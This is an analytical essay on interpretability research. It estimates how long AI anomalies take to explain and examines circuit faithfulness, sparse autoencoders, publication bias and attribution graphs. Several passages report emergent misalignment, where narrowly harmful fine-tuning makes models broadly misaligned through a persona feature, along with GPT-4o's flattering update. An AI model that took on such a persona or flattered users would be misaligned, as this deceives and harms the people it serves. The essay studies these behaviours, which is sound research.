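| 0 | Emergent misalignment explained | 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 12 | Adversarial examples explained | 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 13 | Goblins drop out, still open | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 15 | Glitch tokens explained | 6 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 16 | Repeated-word breakdown explained | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 17 | Grokking explained | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
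| 20 | Flattering update drops out, still open | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 48 | Attention sinks explained | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 81 | Cat and car neuron drops out, still open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |

The median delay is 17 months, the first time at which S is 0.5 or lower. This is only a month and a half longer than the median of the solved cases. The difference is larger for slow cases. All the solved cases were explained within four years, but on the Kaplan–Meier estimate about a fifth of anomalies are still unexplained by then, though only two cases remained by that point.

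Moving a start date changes the median slightly. If the clock for grokking starts with the longer version that Power and colleagues published in January 2022, the lag for grokking falls from 17 months to 9 and the overall median falls to 16. Starting the clock for attention sinks in September 2023, when they got that name, also gives 16. (The explanation is older than the name, so its lag counts as zero.)

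With nine cases the margin of error is very wide. The usual way to calculate it is Greenwood's formula:

standard error of S = S × √(sum of d ÷ (n × (n − d)))

The standard error at 17 months is 0.39 × √0.198, or about 0.17. A 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the share of cases still open at 17 months could be anywhere from 5 to 73 per cent. Even this range assumes that the nine cases are a random sample, which they are not.

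The method also assumes that cases which drop out are as likely to be solved as those that stay. This is doubtful for the two OpenAI cases. The company has withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o and changed the training that produced the goblins, so it has little reason to run the missing experiments, and outsiders can't run them. Both cases could easily never be solved. If so, S should be higher than the table gives from month 15 onwards (0.33 instead of 0.19 at 48 months), but the median would still be 17 months.

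### Looser and stricter end points

The choice of end point matters far more than any of these adjustments.

| The clock stops when | Cases that reach it | Cases still open | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a hypothesis | 9 | 0 | Under 1 month |
| An explanation passes a test, including OpenAI's rollback and the end of the Nerdy personality | 8 | 1 | 15 months |
| An explanation of the training cause or mechanism passes a test | 6 | 3 | 17 months |
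| The same, with reopened and disputed cases counted as open | 2 | 7 | Cannot be estimated |

A hypothesis usually appears almost immediately. In six of the nine cases, it appeared in the same month as the first report, so S is 0.33 at zero months. For the flattering update, it took four days from the end of the rollout.

Many of these early hypotheses explained little. The repeated-word breakdown first appeared in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, that paper gave only an intuitive account of the cause and called on others to investigate. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes the first explanation of emergent misalignment as a vague reference to a "malicious persona". The cat and car neuron also had a hypothesis from the start, but it may be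 wrong.

Under the strictest version, an anomaly counts as explained only if the explanation has passed a test and researchers no longer seriously dispute it. Glitch tokens and the repeated-word breakdown meet this standard, at least for the cause of the failures. Researchers still disagree about what produces adversarial examples and what attention sinks are for, so neither meets it.

Grokking doesn't either. Researchers disagree about the roles of weight norms and rounding, and grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict values for new points from their similarity to known ones. Neither contains circuits, so competing circuits can't explain grokking in them. New theories kept appearing in 2025. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) cites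 one that treats grokking as a change in entanglement, an idea from quantum physics.

Emergent misalignment is the hardest case to classify because its leading explanation keeps passing tests. The explanation is that harmful training data strengthens a persona the model had already learned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open models. Strengthening single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned them nearly to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

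Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the persona exists before the harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers twice, telling it once that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious. Because only the description of the speaker changed, differences in the activations had to come from that description, and he used them to find a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout the harmful training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while blocking equally many random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers broadly misaligned.

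That is good evidence that these directions matter. But blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad habit it was meant to learn, so the experiment doesn't show why that habit spreads. All the results come from one model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still described the reason for the spread as an open question, partly because training set-ups differ too much between studies for anyone to test the competing explanations against each other.

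A less cautious reader could reasonably count emergent misalignment as explained in June 2025, when two groups independently found similar mechanisms. S would then level off at 0.63 instead of 0.75. Both are above 0.5, so there is no median delay to report.

### What the dates leave out

Emergent misalignment, like CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple, has a lag of zero because the anomaly and its explanation were published together. Such a lag reflects how researchers divide their work into papers. If Betley's team had published the strange behaviour first and the experiment with the reframed code later, the lag would be longer for the same work. The lag for the first hypothesis about glitch tokens also leaves out private work. Rumbelow and Watkins describe their post as the product of two months' work, so they may have known about the strings for weeks before publishing it.

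A test published with the first report may also be less reliable than later ones, because nobody else has had time to check it. When Nadaf repeated Betley's comparison between the insecure code and its classroom version on the Qwen model, the result, if anything, went the other way. The versions trained on the classroom code gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on the insecure code. He did find a small difference in the expected direction in how the first training step affected the model. This doesn't refute the result for GPT-4o, which is a different model, but it makes a lag of zero a generous figure. Using the June 2025 explanation instead gives a lag of four months. The overall median stays at 17 months if that lag is used or if the case is left out.

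The tools researchers have also distort the record, probably making lags look too short. Someone who finds an oddity with a tool can often begin explaining it with the same tool, while an oddity that no existing tool reveals won't get a first report. Rumbelow and Watkins, for example, found the odd strings in their clusters while developing a way to generate prompts automatically.

The nine cases don't follow that pattern. Researchers found three of them by looking inside a network. Of these, glitch tokens took 15 months to explain, attention sinks took 48, and the cat and car neuron took at least 81. The four solved anomalies that people first noticed in a model's behaviour took 17 months or less. One possible reason is that when a tool explains an oddity immediately, researchers report it as a finding and nobody remembers it as an anomaly.

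The amount of effort also varies enormously, and a lag in calendar months doesn't show whether a problem was hard or neglected. The token " practition" was on Rumbelow and Watkins's list in February 2023, and LessWrong's *Glitch Token Catalog* explained its origin 19 months later, in September 2024. By the contributor's own account, the work took days.

Emergent misalignment, by contrast, attracted several research groups within months, including one with full access to GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI study that identified the "toxic persona" feature, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training, adjusted each one in the model, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment. Few anomalies will get that much attention from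 researchers with access to the model's internals.

All nine cases are well known, and they were included because they were documented well enough to be dated. Famous anomalies probably attract more effort than obscure ones, and unpublished failed attempts are missing. The 17-month figure therefore illustrates how the method works, but it is not an estimate of how long the field takes to explain an anomaly.

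### Are explanations arriving faster?

At first sight they are. The solved anomalies first reported before 2023 took 26 months on average, and those reported since then took 10.

Lists of solved cases can make research seem to be speeding up even when nothing has changed. Suppose that people report ten anomalies every year, and that five take three months to explain and the other five take four years. By December 2026, researchers would have explained all ten anomalies from 2020, after an average of 25.5 months. From 2025, they would have explained only the five quick ones, after an average of three months. Research would seem to have become eight times faster.

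Counting the unsolved cases removes most of the apparent progress in the real data as well. The Kaplan–Meier median is 17 months for the four anomalies reported before 2023 and 16 months for the five reported since. This comparison is fragile because S stays at exactly 0.5 from month 17 to month 48 among the earlier four, so one more slow case would have made their median much longer.

Explanations may come faster now that many more people do this kind of work and have newer tools. Wang and colleagues, for example, could use sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed for language models only after 2022. But explanations could also take longer, since the flattery and the goblins arose in closed commercial models after many overlapping changes to training. Nine cases are too few to show which effect is stronger.

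A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many cases would be enough. Suppose the rate at which researchers explain open anomalies has doubled, which would roughly halve the typical lag. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this between two periods with equally many anomalies, one needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 65

explained cases. The 1.96 sets the usual limit on false alarms and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80 per cent. There are six explained cases here, so even a doubling would probably go undetected.

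## How much of a behaviour do the explanations account for?

A tested explanation may still cover only some inputs, reproduce only part of the effect, identify a cause but no mechanism, or apply to only some models. The same explanation can do well in some of these respects and badly in others, so a single percentage rarely describes how much of an anomaly researchers understand.

The earlier explanations are incomplete in different ways. The account of adversarial examples as useful but non-robust features leaves out altered images that fool only one network. Massive activations account for only about half of the attention sink in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Three other explanations lack depth. Researchers have tied glitch tokens to rare training text but haven't found the mechanism that turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute". OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward and the flattery to a bundle of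 changes, but went no further. The persona account of emergent misalignment has held up in several models but doesn't explain why a narrow lesson brings out a broad persona.

Other explanations cover only some models. The Clock account requires networks to store numbers on circles, but most of the one-layer networks that Zhong's team trained to add didn't. The weight norm controls when grokking happens in some networks, but LayerNorm changes the effect. Researchers tested the explanation of the repeated-word breakdown in open models and could not test it in ChatGPT. The cat and car neuron has no tested explanation to classify.

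### Faithfulness, and what an average can hide

For circuits, researchers can measure the share of the effect. They neutralise everything outside the circuit, run what is left, and compare its score with that of the whole model. The usual measure is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted baseline) ÷ (full model score − corrupted baseline)

The corrupted baseline is the score the model gets when the input lacks the information the task requires. Take again the letter that mentions Ingrid Berg near the top and breaks off after the word "Ingrid". The full model gives "Berg" a probability of 90 per cent. Suppose that it still gives "Berg" 10 per cent when somebody changes the surname at the top, and that the suspected circuit, running alone on the original letter, gives it 74 per cent:

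faithfulness = (74 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.8

Without the baseline, the circuit would score 74 ÷ 90, or 82 per cent. An empty circuit, which does nothing, would score 11 per cent instead of zero.

Researchers normally average faithfulness over many inputs, which can hide complete failures. Suppose that on eight of ten such letters the circuit gives "Berg" almost 100 per cent, more than the full model does, for a faithfulness of about 1.125. On the other two it gives "Berg" 10 per cent, for a faithfulness of zero. The average is 0.9, although the circuit doesn't work at all on a fifth of the letters.

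### Finding the right name in a sentence

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads, can correctly complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it does this. They picked the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice and output the other.

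The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The measure was the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

The team worked backwards from the output. They replaced an attention head's contribution with what the same head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had found. This gave them a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

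| Heads | Number | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads (three classes) | 9 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Pass this on, so that the name movers avoid "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
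| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are off |

Several of these roles are well supported. For example, the team calculated what a name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads carry information about which name occurred twice and where it first occurred, and that the position matters more.

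The circuit on its own reached a logit difference of 3.10, 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline, but this probably makes little difference here, because the logit difference should be close to zero when the model has no information about the names.

### The missing parts of the circuit

When the team then switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, far less than expected, because the backup heads took over. The team suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they didn't test this. They could also only guess why the negative name movers work against the right answer. These heads might keep the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalises confident wrong answers.

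Backup heads show why faithfulness isn't enough. If a model has two independent ways of doing something, a circuit containing only one of them can reproduce the behaviour. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should get worse by similar amounts.

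The circuit behaved much like the full model when the team removed the same heads from both, either at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the removals that would separate the two most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's normal logit difference. The heads in these sets came from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. So the model can use parts that the circuit leaves out, which the team couldn't identify.

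Most of the model's feed-forward blocks also went unexplained. Removing any one block except the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task.

### Copy suppression

An explanation of the negative heads came 11 months later, in October 2023. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text instead of sentences about Mary and John. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict another "love". Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers the score for repeating it, which leaves more probability for "war". It does the same to "Mary" in the sentences about names, even though "Mary" is the correct next word there.

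To measure how much of the head's work this explains, the team removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from switching off the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left ÷ change with the head off)

Removing everything the head does except copy suppression changes the predictions 23.1 per cent as much as switching the head off, so copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. In the one per cent of cases where the head matters most, it explains 88.1 per cent.

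McDougall and colleagues' explanation covers far more inputs than the original circuit did, because it describes what one head does across all kinds of text. But it covers only one of the model's 144 heads, and they say they can't predict exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. They offer several theories of why models develop such heads but don't settle on one. They also found weaker signs of the same behaviour in some other models but didn't work out the mechanism there.

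Copy suppression also explains part of the puzzle about the backup heads. When the name movers are off, nothing promotes "Mary", so the negative heads have nothing to suppress. They stop pulling its score down, which accounts for 39 per cent of the compensation for the loss. Much of the rest comes from the backup heads, which attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. How they detect the copying was still unclear. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) has since used the eight backup heads as a test case for whether a new method can find hidden backups.

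The 87 per cent is a share of a task, the 76.9 per cent is a share of one head's effect, and the 39 per cent is a share of the compensation after damage, so they can't be combined into one figure for how well researchers understand GPT-2 small.

### How firm is the 87 per cent?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again using variations of the method. Wang's team had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with an average over other sentences. Using the output from a single other sentence instead lowered the score. So did neutralising the outside heads at every word rather than only at the positions the circuit specifies. Cutting connections between components, which arguably matches the team's hypothesis best, gave a median score well over 100 per cent.

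These variations test slightly different things, which is part of the trouble. Replacing a head's output with an average removes the particular names but keeps the information the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing it with zeros removes both. To pass the second test, a circuit must include the parts that make the model output a name at all, and the task doesn't determine whether a circuit should include them.

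Scores for individual sentences also vary widely around the average. The middle half span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences score tens of thousands of per cent. Such scores can occur when the full model rates the right name only slightly above the wrong one. If the margin for "Mary" is 0.01 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, the circuit scores 30,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences.

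Accounting for more of a behaviour can also require a much larger explanation. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that a circuit for this task in an ordinarily trained model needs 1,000 connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90 and 16,000 to reach 95. A version trained to resist adversarial attacks needed only 2,000 for 95 per cent, so the number needed depends on the model. In the ordinary model, though, going from 85 to 95 per cent adds 15,000 connections, and somebody would still have to work out what they do.

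### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds don't quite add up to the model's original activations, so an explanation based on those features can't account for the remainder. Other methods that use dictionaries of features have the same problem, including Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a single answer.

Researchers usually report what share of the variation in the activations the autoencoder reproduces. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, got 99.96 per cent. That figure is nearly meaningless because of massive activations, the outliers that accompany attention sinks. They stretch the activations so far in one direction that this direction alone contains about 99.89 per cent of the variation. An autoencoder that reproduces it accurately will look almost perfect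 whatever else it misses. Outside that direction, it missed 33 per cent:

share missed overall ≈ 0.0011 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0004

Delisle and Tan found that, across the models they tested, standard autoencoders missed 12 to 33 per cent of the variation outside the main direction.

Researchers measure how much the missing part matters to the model by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction, running the rest of the model and recording how much the loss rises. The rise depends partly on how the autoencoder handles the main direction. When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training an autoencoder and added it back to the reconstruction, the loss rose by up to 44 per cent less.

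*Line of Sight* (2025) tests a model that answers questions about pictures. Replacing the activations for the picture alone barely reduced its accuracy, but replacing those for the text as well brought accuracy close to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. There was little sign of this in the usual loss-based measure, which had looked fairly competitive with results for language models.

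Massive activations also affect which features appear important. When Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting values, about 47 of the 50 most important features in one had no counterpart in another. Removing the main direction before training largely fixed this, but it reduced the error outside that direction by only a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested.

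OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature. The researchers tested the feature by strengthening and suppressing it in the model. Those tests are evidence that the feature contributes to the misalignment even if the autoencoder misses much of the model's activity, but they don't rule out that something it missed also contributes.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

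An autoencoder could reproduce activations well while using the wrong features to describe them. This can't be checked directly in a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and others rare, four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

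They then tried autoencoders on real language models, but fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to their random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard test of feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. Some of them were not entirely random, since one version could still turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees. Even so, a good score on a test that barely distinguishes them from normal autoencoders can't be good evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

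Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. These copies can't do anything useful with language. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description based on example texts, then had to use it to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones.

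The descriptions of features from random models often scored about as well as those from trained ones, particularly in the larger models. Scores fell to around chance in a control that replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token occurred.

A random network turns the same word into roughly the same numbers every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "Tuesday", and "active on Tuesday" is a correct description of it. But the feature comes from the text and reveals nothing that the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract content, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. They say that autoencoders may capture real computation, but that these average scores can't prove it.

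In a similar case in 2009, brain researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that appeared to track the people's emotions. This happened because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on the language model BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave a completely random version of the model 300 sentences from film reviews and recorded its activations. Several patterns in the activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance.

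Their remedy is to repeat every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and count only what exceeds the copy's result. For probes, this eliminated some false findings and made others much smaller. Nadaf's comparison with random directions was a similar control. Méloux and colleagues consider the comparison a very weak test, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. They add that intervention tests don't fully solve the problem, and cite a proof that one family of causal methods can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks.

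### One model, one task and thousands of analyses

If several explanations fit a behaviour, two careful researchers might reach different ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens, partly for legal reasons. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst using the same tool found a different one.

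He went back to GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. In August 2026 he reported the results of running an automatic search for circuits with every combination of settings that published software offered on seven points. There were six working ways to rank connections, 22 ways to neutralise the rest of the model, four measures of success, three thresholds, two kinds of prompt and five samples of sentences:

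6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 analyses

The 22 combine two of the seven points, and a seventh ranking method crashed every time. Mahale had publicly committed to the plan before the main run. In 7,561 analyses, the search found a circuit that met its threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "late layers, few components".

Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, found in 41.1 per cent of analyses, was that the behaviour was in the early layers and spread over many components. The second most common, found in 28.5 per cent, was that it was in the late layers and in few components. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

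The measure of success was the most influential setting, but even if everyone used the same one, 59.4 per cent of pairs would still disagree. Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and looked only at which layers they pointed to, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed. Randomly drawn circuits disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time on the same comparison, so the search does find something real.

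The headline figure is probably too pessimistic, because about a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections. The smallest circuits chose the right name about 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and few researchers would publish one as an explanation. Even among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections, however, more than half of the pairs disagreed. All pairs agreed at 5,000 connections and above, but this means little, since circuits that large probably include so many components that they all get the same description.

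Mahale studied one model and one task, and says the result may not hold for larger models. The result also concerns automatic searches that only select connections. Wang's team spent much of their effort testing what each class of head does, and the name movers copy names whatever settings a circuit search uses. But if a report contains only a circuit and a faithfulness score, readers can't tell how much of the circuit depends on the search settings.

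### When part of an explanation is enough

One reply is that nobody needs a complete explanation. An engineer can know which part of an engine overheats without explaining every vibration. Méloux and colleagues themselves hold that an explanation is a model of the network, useful to the extent that it helps people predict and control what the network does.

The circuit for indirect objects supports this, because it had known gaps and still predicted a new kind of mistake. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice and choosing the other. If so, mentioning the right name twice should cause errors. They tested passages that introduce John and Mary, mention Mary again in a separate sentence, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, compared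 with 0.7 per cent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The team acknowledge that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when it makes the mistake.

Partial explanations have also been enough to fix models. The researchers who traced the repeated-word breakdown to attention sinks fixed it with a small change to the model, although the purpose of the sinks is still in dispute. Nadaf prevented broad misalignment without knowing why the narrow lesson spreads, though his method also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson.

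How complete an explanation needs to be therefore depends on its use. Knowing one of the routes by which a model reaches its answers can be enough to predict some of its mistakes, but an engineer has to know all of them to make sure that the model never does something again. If an engineer tried to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences by removing the three name movers, the heads that do most to produce the answer, the backup heads would take over and the logit difference would fall by only 5 per cent.

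## Are unexplained cases left out of the published record?

An incomplete explanation can still be published, and readers can then look for the gaps. But a researcher who studies an anomaly for six months without explaining it usually has no paper to write. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem, after the place where such work ends up.

Researchers in other fields have tried to measure how many results go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that researchers in the same study were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and 40 points more likely to publish them. Many null results are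 therefore lost before an editor or reviewer sees them.

In interpretability research, no study appears to have measured how many attempts to explain an anomaly fail, or how many of those failures become public.

### Why counting papers doesn't give the success rate

Suppose that a share s of all attempts succeed, and that researchers publish successes with probability a and failures with probability b. Then

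published success rate = sa ÷ (sa + (1 − s)b)

In a hypothetical field, researchers make 250 attempts and 50 succeed, a success rate of 20 per cent. They publish 80 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, or 40 papers about successes and 20 about failures. Counting the papers would give a success rate of 67 per cent, more than three times the true rate.

Nobody could calculate the 20 per cent from those papers, because very different fields could have produced the same 60 papers. In each row of this table, researchers have 50 successes and publish 40 of them.

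| Share of failures published (b) | Failed attempts | All attempts | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 75 | 67% |
| 40% | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 200 | 250 | 20% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 5% |

What the reader lacks is the ratio of b to a. With it, the correction is easy:

true odds of success = published odds × b ÷ a

In the hypothetical field, the published odds of success are 40 to 20, or 2. Multiplying them by 0.1 ÷ 0.8 gives 0.25, or one success for every four failures.

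The correction can be enormous. Lee cites a comparison between ordinary psychology papers, 96 per cent of which reported positive results, and registered reports, which journals promise to publish whatever the outcome. Among those, the share was 44 per cent. If both groups tested equally promising ideas, positive results were about 30 times as likely to reach print as negative ones. (They may not have done, since a guarantee of publication could attract people with riskier ideas.)

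Psychology's ratio shouldn't be applied to interpretability, where an experiment can take an afternoon and people post results on forums. Even a large number of unpublished failures wouldn't mean that most anomalies stay unexplained, because several groups may work on the same anomaly and only one has to succeed. If five groups work independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. In practice, the groups would probably use similar tools and get stuck in similar places, which makes the real chance lower.

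### One prompt in four

Researchers occasionally disclose how often they failed. The most useful example is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, arrives at particular answers. The paper reports that its main tool, the attribution graph, provided "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that the share is hard to quantify precisely.

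The 25 per cent figure is imprecise, partly because the sentence reporting it doesn't give the number of prompts. The margin of error would run from about 12 to 38 per cent with 40 prompts, and from about 21 to 29 per cent with 400. How the team chose its prompts probably matters more, as does what counted as "satisfying", which was judged by people who had built the tool. Many of the prompts were also ordinary questions that the model answered correctly, so the figure isn't a success rate for anomalies, which could be higher or lower.

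Lindsey and colleagues say that the examples they highlight are success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Almost no failures appear among the case studies, so the published success rate would be close to 100 per cent whether the tool worked on a quarter of prompts or on one in fifty. Without a separate estimate of how often the tool works, readers would have been badly misled.

The paper also reports how often the researchers observed one of its best-known findings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words sometimes become active before the second line begins. For a first line that ended in "grab it", these included "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other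 half, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or their tool missed the plan.

Mahale reports the results of all 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small, including the failures, and 48 per cent of them found a circuit that met the threshold. But they all tried to answer the same question, so this rate doesn't show how often researchers succeed with a new one.

A success rate of a quarter is more useful to people who can choose their prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within two hours, although checking takes longer. Someone studying how language models work in general can therefore try four prompts in a day and write about the one that made sense, but a company that needs to know why its model gave a particular alarming answer can't switch to another prompt.

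### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to get from one prompt to one output token. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

They begin by training a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the model's feed-forward blocks do to a set of activations instead of reproducing the activations. Most of its features are inactive at any one time. Their transcoder works across layers, so a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

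Next they run a prompt through the model with the feed-forward blocks replaced by the transcoder, which imitates them imperfectly. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, a version built from the largest transcoder picked the same next token as the original only half the time, on a set of tokens that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence. To make the two versions match exactly on the prompt under study, the researchers add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed.

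With those parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The total input to a feature is the sum of all the influences on it. Consider the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". With invented numbers, suppose that the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", that a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 1, and that an error node adds 1:

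(4 × 0.5) + (3 × 1) + 1 = 6

A third of the input then comes from "Texas", half from "say a capital", and a sixth from something that nobody can interpret.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the ones that matter least to the output. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain. The researchers label features by reading texts that activate them and combine similar features by hand.

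The graph is still a hypothesis, because it describes the model with the transcoder in it, so the researchers test it by intervening in the original model. In the Dallas example, the graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

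### What a successful graph still omits

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to particular words. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but it omits the more interesting part, which is how the model found that word by searching for what had followed "Aunt" before. Researchers had explained this part years earlier in much smaller models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own result could be seen as a step back.

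They had the same trouble with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributed the model's answer, "B", to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. They say that in many such cases the omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this four months later, in July, with a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the result to the graph. The one-quarter figure predates this method, so the share could well be higher now.

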